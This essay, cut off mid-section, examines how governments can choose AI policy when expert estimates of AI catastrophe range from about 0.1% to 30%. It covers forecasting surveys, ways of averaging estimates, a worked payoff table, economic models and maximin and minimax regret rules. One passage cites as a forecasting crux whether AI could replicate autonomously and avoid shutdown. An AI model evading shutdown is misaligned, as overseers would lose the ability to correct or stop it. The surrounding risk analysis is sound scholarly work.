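# Choosing AI policy when experts disagree about catastrophic risk: minimax regret, robust decision-making, value of information and option value

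## How far apart are estimates of AI catastrophe, and why is that a problem for policy?

Artificial intelligence may bring large benefits, but some of the people who know the technology best think it could also kill much of humanity. Others who know it well put the chance close to zero. Governments have to choose a policy for AI companies while this disagreement lasts, even if that policy is to leave them alone. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for this situation, some of which require an agreed probability of disaster. Which rules a government can use depends on how far apart the estimates are and whether evidence or argument could bring them closer.

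A catastrophe estimate is a probability that AI will cause a disaster of a defined size by a given date. People often quote only the percentage, but changing the size and the date can change it by a factor of a hundred or more.

### What forecasters say

The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute, which studies prediction methods, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The survey also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events over short horizons.

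In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The expert medians appear below, next to those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran with the same 10% threshold from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023.

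| Median chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The institute says risk is roughly five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk rises more than twelvefold, from a very small base. The 2026 expert median therefore ranges from under one in a thousand to one in ten, depending on the date and the pace of progress, even before accounting for disagreement among experts.

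Individual forecasters also disagree much more than the group medians suggest. A separate question in the tournament covered extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. But the 5th percentile of all individual answers was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. Those percentiles exclude seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. People who work on existential risk give higher estimates than either group's median. Among 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on the subject, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 25%. That group is heavily self-selected, since people who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of it.

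Some of the spread is probably noise from the way people handle small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell below one in ten million. Experts' answers may depend less on how the question is asked, but a difference between 0.1% and 0.3% still isn't good evidence of a considered disagreement.

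Estimates also depend heavily on how the disaster is defined. The ninth wave also included a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters' estimate was higher than the experts', whereas in 2022 their estimate for the large catastrophe had been far lower. This suggests that the dispute is mostly about how bad things could get, and much less about whether AI will do serious harm at all.

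Another survey from 2026 shows how easily the two questions can be confused. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. According to the University of Queensland's summary (2026), they thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to bring catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. These probabilities are far higher than the panel's 0.08% or 1%, but they are for a lower threshold of harm. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the toll in the panel's question. The same experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five, so many of them evidently think policy can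 make catastrophe less likely.

### An attempt to argue it out

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. If the gap came from haste or ignorance, that time and argument should have narrowed it.

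In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration" between 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. The concerned group came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community, a movement in which AI risk is a leading worry. Both sides spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

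The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

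An estimate of catastrophe risk usually includes a forecast of what governments will do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants in the 2026 panel expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before any disaster could reach the 10% threshold. Someone may therefore give a low estimate because she expects strict rules, and using her estimate to argue against strict rules would be circular. Governments need to know the probability of catastrophe under each policy they might choose, but surveys rarely ask for that.

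Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible causes of the disagreement. The first was that participants had not engaged properly, but each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which was moderate evidence against this. The second was that the two sides expected different things in the near term. To test this, participants proposed "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's views the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a small reduction after seven years of waiting. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later tried to find more informative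 questions.

Differences in long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains would probably arrive by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being.

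This disagreement reflected a difference in outlook. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the record of more intelligent species, especially humans, driving less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, where the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader objected that this second difference may come more from the positions being defended than from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has no example in it to cite and must argue from theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position depends on them. Both points seem right, but neither provides an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

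Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the earlier tournament. Months of argument should have changed the forecasts of people who weigh evidence according to probability theory, but not necessarily those of people who look for confirmation and know that no embarrassing result will arrive in their lifetime. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

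The two camps could still want the same policy. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Whether that is true depends on what the response costs, how much risk it removes and how the government decides.

### Why track records do not settle it

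One way to choose between the camps is to trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years.

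These results count against superforecasters' judgement of the pace of AI progress, and superforecasters give the lowest estimates of catastrophe. But Todd scored predictions of progress, and nobody can yet score predictions of catastrophe. The link measured so far between the two skills is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved. On four AI milestones, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

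Faster progress should still raise the estimates of people who share the 2026 panel's view that a rapid world is about five times as dangerous as a slow one, and who now think the rapid world is likelier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared answers given nine months apart to a related question, how much AI will matter to society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. We shouldn't expect the same for estimates of catastrophe, because the two sides in the 2023 collaboration already agreed that very powerful AI was likely this century and still ended more than a hundredfold apart.

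AI systems might one day help judge between these estimates. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unknown how far that success extends to very unusual questions, such as whether civilisation will end.

### Deep uncertainty

Meanwhile, on 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Whoever signs such an order is choosing under deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), a chapter from a book on climate risk, lists disagreement about priorities, goals and values among the difficulties, along with unpredictable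 systems. Two officials could agree on a 3% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about a pause because one of them cares more about the medicines it would delay.

Economists often use "deep uncertainty" more narrowly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats it as a synonym for "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that the decision maker can list the possible states of the world ("states of nature") but places no probabilities on them. When people refuse to admit this uncertainty, the result is what Dominitz and Manski call "dueling certitudes", in which different individuals hold competing strong beliefs that lack a credible foundation. A debate in which one side insists that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the other insists on 30% can easily become an example.

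One response is to pool the estimates into a single probability and proceed as if it were known. Other responses work with the whole range of estimates. A small example with every number shown makes these approaches easier to compare.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI without a catastrophe is worth 100 units to society, and that a catastrophe costs 1,000 units. The probability of catastrophe without new rules, *p*, is 0.1% in the low-risk case, 3% in the middle case and 30% in the high-risk case. The government can choose among four policies, each of which costs something and removes a share of the risk.

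| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Payoff | Low (0.1%) | Middle (3%) | High (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | none | 100 − 1000*p* | 99 | 70 | −200 |
| Light measures | 1 | 20% | 99 − 800*p* | 98.2 | 75 | −141 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 60% | 80 − 400*p* | 79.6 | 68 | −40 |
| Long pause | 90 | 90% | 10 − 100*p* | 9.9 | 7 | −20 |

In the middle case, light measures cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, from 3% to 2.4%. The government starts with 100, loses 1 to the measures and has an expected loss of 24 from catastrophe (2.4% of 1,000), so the payoff is 75. Each entry is therefore already an average over catastrophe and no catastrophe for a known *p*, but the government doesn't know which column it is in.

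The columns show why the disagreement is a problem. In the low case, no new rules ranks best, followed by light measures, strict licensing and the long pause. In the high case, the order is reversed. A government that believed the sceptics would choose no new rules, one that believed the concerned group would choose the long pause, and each would think the other reckless.

The three cases roughly match the survey estimates, though the surveys worded their questions differently. The low case is close to the sceptics' median in the 2023 collaboration, the middle case equals the tournament experts' median for extinction, and the high case is a little above where the concerned group began. Dominitz and Manski warn that the choice of states can change which action looks best, so it is worth testing probabilities outside this range. Lowering the probability to one in a million leaves every payoff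 within one unit of its value in the low case. Raising it to 50% changes the payoffs much more, with "no new rules" scoring −400 and the long pause −40.

The example also assumes values that people dispute. A pause might remove much less than 90% of the risk, and the benefits of AI might be larger or smaller than 100. They could well be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. The example's loss of 90 from the long pause represents giving up most gains of that kind.

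An option is *dominated* if another option does at least as well in every risk case and better in at least one. None of the four policies is dominated. A registration scheme that cost 1 and removed no risk would be dominated, because having no new rules is better in every case. Almost all decision theorists agree that dominated options should be discarded, but they disagree about how to choose among the rest.

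*Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a given risk case than the best available policy for that case. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff of policy *c* in case *s*, then its regret there is

$$\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s),$$

where *d* runs over all the available policies. In the high case the best available payoff is the pause's −20, so having no new rules, at −200, carries a regret of 180. In the low case having no new rules is itself the best policy, and its regret is zero. The word has nothing to do with how anybody feels afterwards.

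The policy terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" cause a good deal of confusion because they compare a measure with not taking it, whereas regret compares it with the best option under each risk estimate. A *no-regret measure* is worth its cost under every estimate considered. A *low-regret measure* loses little under the estimates where it isn't worth its cost. Light measures narrowly fail to be no-regret, since in the low case they cost 1 and prevent only 0.2 of expected damage, a net loss of 0.8. They are low-regret if 0.8 counts as little. A version that cost 0.1 and removed the same fifth of the risk would be a no-regret measure, because it would beat having no new rules in all three cases. But in the high case its payoff would be −140.1, compared with −20 for the pause, so it would have a regret of 120.1.

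## Can the estimates be averaged and costs weighed against benefits in the usual way?

The usual way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to settle on a single probability for each outcome, calculate each policy's expected value (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and choose the policy with the highest. In the worked example, the only unknown is *p*, the chance of catastrophe without new rules, so a government with a figure for *p* could use the payoff formulas to find that policy.

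Each stricter policy costs more than the one before it and removes more of the risk. Since a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, stepping up to the stricter policy pays when

$$p > \frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{extra share of risk removed} \times 1000}.$$

Light measures cost 1 unit more than no new rules and remove 20% of the risk, so they are worth having when *p* is above 0.5%. Strict licensing costs 19 units more than light measures and removes another 40% of the risk, so it is worth the extra cost when *p* is above 4.75%. The long pause costs 70 units more than licensing and removes another 30%, so it is worth the extra cost when *p* is above about 23.3%.

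| Probability of catastrophe | Policy with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | No new rules |
| 0.5% to 4.75% | Light measures |
| 4.75% to 23.3% | Strict licensing |
| Above 23.3% | Long pause |

A government using this method only needs to know which band the probability falls in, but the low, middle and high cases (0.1%, 3% and 30%) fall in three different bands. The bands also depend on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, every break-even point would fall by a factor of ten, and the pause would be best at any probability above 2.3%, which includes the middle case.

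### Which average?

Pooling the estimates of 0.1%, 3% and 30% by taking their arithmetic mean gives about 11%. At that probability, licensing has by far the highest expected value at 35.9, compared with 10.7 for light measures, −1.0 for the pause and −10.3 for no new rules.

The geometric mean of the three estimates (multiply them and take the cube root) is about 2.1%. At that probability, light measures score 82.4, no new rules 79.2, licensing 71.7 and the pause 7.9. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of the probabilities. Here that gives 2.3%, and light measures still score highest. So two officials could accept the same three estimates, payoffs and decision rule and still disagree about whether to license AI companies, only because they average the estimates differently.

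If one of the three estimates is right, and the government thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, then the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. Averaging a policy's payoffs across the three risk cases gives the same expected payoff as using that mean, which for licensing is (79.6 + 68 − 40)/3 = 35.9. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument for the arithmetic mean and adds that taking the geometric mean of the odds breaks the rules of probability. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds comes to 32.5% for every event, which adds up to only 97.5%. Rescaling the figures fixes the sum, but then the pooled probability of one event depends on which other events the experts were asked about.

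The choice of pooling method also depends on the purpose of the pooled number. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that arithmetic averaging can be defended as a fair way to represent a group, but not as the best reading of the evidence. For reading the evidence, they favour geometric pooling when the experts share the same information. One attraction is that if new evidence arrives and everyone agrees how strong it is, the group gets the same answer whether its members update before or after pooling. When each expert holds private information, they recommend multiplying instead of averaging. If two people start at 50% and separate evidence brings each of them down to 25%, their combined estimate should be 10%, which is lower than any average of their answers could be.

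AI forecasters don't fit neatly into this scheme. Participants in the 2022 tournament traded arguments for months, so they shared much of their information, which favors the geometric mean. But the disagreement that remained after the 2023 collaboration was largely about outlook. That looks more like a choice between rival models, one of which may be roughly right, which favors the arithmetic mean. The second description seems closer to the government's problem, but not by enough to settle which mean to use.

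A single extreme estimate can also dominate either mean. Suppose the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of 0.1%, about the 5th percentile of individual tournament answers. The arithmetic mean would still be 11%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.2%, and the government would scrap its light measures. A single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others are. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates, and the 30% estimate supplies ten of its eleven percentage points. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people putting the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth putting it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter described a case that nobody could distinguish from the lottery by the numbers alone, but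 in which the outlier is right. Asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, nine people guess one in 100 million, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus.

The same commenters argued about which method is more accurate. One reported that on ordinary forecasting questions, averaging log odds or taking the median is far more accurate than averaging probabilities. This is evidence for geometric pooling, but it comes from questions whose answers become known, and a method can do well on those while handling extreme disagreements badly.

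Equal weighting is another assumption, but in this example the weights can change a fair amount without changing the result. If the low and middle cases split the remaining weight, licensing comes out best whenever the high case has between about 11% and 77%. Someone who gives the high case a one-in-eight chance of being right should therefore choose licensing. But licensing isn't the best policy in any of the three cases, so anyone sure of one of them would prefer a different policy.

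Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single pooling method suits every occasion. One alternative they discuss is to keep the disagreement, so that estimates of 20% and 40% become a range from 20% to 40%. In the worked example, the range would run from 0.1% to 30% and overlap all four bands, so expected value alone couldn't pick a policy.

### How much risk is growth worth?

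Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to derive the trade-off between AI's benefits and its dangers from standard assumptions about what people value. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

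where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly extinction risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is now about 6.

With a yearly risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until it is rich enough for *v* to reach 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below *v*'s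 starting value of 6, so society shouldn't switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that he made up both risk figures.

A second model calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for AI, so it doesn't need the yearly figure. In this model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature of utility (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
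|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk, because well-being has a ceiling. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited wealth is worth 7. Ordinary growth would raise the discounted average to 6.5 anyway, so AI adds half a unit out of 7, and society should accept a risk of up to 0.5/7. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. Like avoiding extinction, halving the death rate saves lives, and it raises the acceptable risk at *γ* = 2 from 4.9% to 29%.

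Two economists who agreed that the risk was 3% could therefore disagree about whether to take it, if one thought *γ* was 2 and the other thought it was 3. But if both expected AI to halve the death rate, they would accept even a 26% risk.

Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the distant future counts for more, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and *γ* at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction destroys more of what society values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster. In a version with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would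 still justify a 50% risk of extinction. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt how the model adds up welfare. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which Jones acknowledges many people would reject.

Governments also have more options than these models allow. In the models, society either takes the AI with its risk or does without it, and cannot spend money on safety or wait for the risk to fall. An online extension of the work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of pausing for safety research. It also allows for growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risk.

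### How much is safety worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes it as given that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes sometime in the next two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

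The full model starts with a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to future people (as many of them as are alive today) raises the best amount to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the other main assumptions varying widely. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and hard to reduce. The best amount is also zero at the low case's 0.1% risk, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

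The 15.8% figure appears to be far too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to almost 1.6 years of GDP, and it reduces the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life saved in ten years' time at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of what it costs. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years of cost and nothing else changed, spending would be worthwhile above an initial risk of about 2.4%, or about 0.8% with the modest weight on future people. The middle case would exceed both thresholds and the low case neither, so the result depends more on the risk estimate than it appears to from the headline figures.

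The simpler point about what avoiding a 1% risk is worth still holds. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. But the value of a life is used only to estimate the benefit of reducing risk. How much risk a given budget would remove is at least as important, and Jones had to assume it.

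### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object both to averaging the estimates and to using them to weigh costs against benefits. They start from the principle that when a state limits people's freedom, it owes them reasons they could accept, and they don't count a forecaster's hunch as such a reason.

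A forecaster could try to justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Another basis is theory, which astronomers use when they estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts with the physics of impacts. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions.

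Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be long enough to show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. But under the first rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to lean high. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

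This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but a weaker argument that the true figure is low. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, which is more a political judgement than a judgement about probability.

They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that when the probabilities are so uncertain, and whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The objection is reasonable in the worked example, where the three interventions have no benefit besides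 reducing the risk of catastrophe and so aren't worth their cost when the risk is negligible. A government that required policies to pass that test would adopt no new rules, just as it would if it were sure that *p* was below 0.5%.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, make a general version of this reply. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, borrows it from the economist Milton Friedman. People who say they can't put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely. A more formal argument is that anyone whose bets don't fit the laws of probability can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose. People can refuse strange bets, but Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker can't refuse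 to decide, because doing nothing is also a decision, and society bears the loss if that decision is wrong.

The reply shows that nobody escapes the risk by declining to estimate it, but not that the implied probability is a good estimate. A government that chooses licensing acts *as if* *p* were between 4.75% and 23.3%, but it might have chosen licensing by another decision rule, without holding any view about *p*. Phillips-Robins accepts that human judgement of probabilities is full of biases and concludes that governments should work on making better estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that there is nothing on which to base an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

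A further difficulty, according to Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) in *Dark Speculation*, is that nobody can even list the disasters that need probabilities for the most advanced AI. They propose that some teams write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. A partial precedent is a 2024 exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified details such as the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. But the program told insurers to assume the bomb had gone off, so the exercise gives them practice in estimating losses, not probabilities.

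### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another well-known problem with expected value is that a large enough loss outweighs everything else, even if its probability is minute. Suppose a catastrophe in the worked example caused a loss of a million units because it also prevented the lives of countless future people. The long pause would then be best whenever *p* was above about 0.023%, which includes both the low case and the high case. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

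Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a minuscule chance of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion at least, and many estimates are far higher. With a large enough figure, the mere suggestion of danger would have been enough to justify banning the machines. Yet it is hard to say exactly where this reasoning fails. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than certainly saving one, and a slightly smaller chance of saving many more looks better still. Repeating the trade eventually leads to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives, and anyone who rejects that gamble has to reject one of the steps.

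His practical answer is to be more distrustful of a claim the larger the benefit it promises. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives suggests a mistake in the analysis, while a claim that it will save ten may well be right. On some models of how to weigh such claims against prior experience, the expected benefit of a policy falls as the promised benefit rises.

This problem is less serious for AI than the comparison with Pascal suggests. Chances of 3% or 30% aren't tiny, and people routinely buy insurance against much smaller ones. The objection applies fully to arguments that combine a very low estimate with the value of all future generations. Shulman and Thornley also reject such arguments as a basis for public policy, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

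A related difficulty is how bad the worst outcomes could be. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with estimates that give a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubles. If extreme values are rare, as they are for human height, almost all of that 5% lies below six degrees. If they are common, as they are for stock-market moves, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some standard assumptions the expected loss is then infinite. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss at human extinction, but the answer then depends on the cap they choose. The worked example uses a cap of 1,000 units, and the analysis gives no reason not to use 10,000.

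### What government agencies do

The US government has often left catastrophes that are hard to quantify out of its cost-benefit analyses. Federal agencies have to weigh costs and benefits when they propose major regulations, following the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on preventing bioterrorism, reducing pandemic risk or controlling misaligned AI. Some of the models behind the official social cost of carbon ignored extreme warming. The Supreme Court has also let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. In the worked example, an agency that rounds *p* down to zero chooses no new rules, and it can do so without defending a probability below 0.5%.

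Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular to require agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of policies that affect catastrophic risks, including the uncertainty in the main assumptions. If the result depended on a very low probability of an enormous loss, agencies would also have to make a plausible case in words. Because the circular covers only formal rule-making, he also drafted an executive order. It would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, with expert estimates of their probability and size and proposals for reducing them.

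These changes would make it harder to ignore a risk by default. They would also let Congress and the public challenge the reasoning, which would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification. But an agency reporting on AI would still receive expert estimates ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Unless it explained how it had combined them, its analysis could support anything from no new rules to a long pause.

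## Should policy guard against the worst outcome or against the largest regret?

A government that can't settle on one probability of catastrophe can use two well-known decision rules that work with the range of estimates without averaging or weighting them. *Maximin* picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret across the risk cases is smallest. A policy's regret in each case is how far it falls short of the best policy available in that case. In the worked example, maximin picks the long pause and minimax regret picks strict licensing.

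### Preparing for the worst

To apply maximin, a government finds each policy's lowest payoff in the payoff table and chooses the policy whose lowest payoff is highest. All four policies do worst in the high case, where no new rules scores −200, light measures −141, licensing −40 and the pause −20, so the government chooses the pause. The low and middle cases don't affect this choice, so it would stay the same even if a hundred more experts gave estimates of 3%.

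Maximin is one way to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a serious danger before anyone has shown how likely it is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) traces the argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited only special situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the alternatives.

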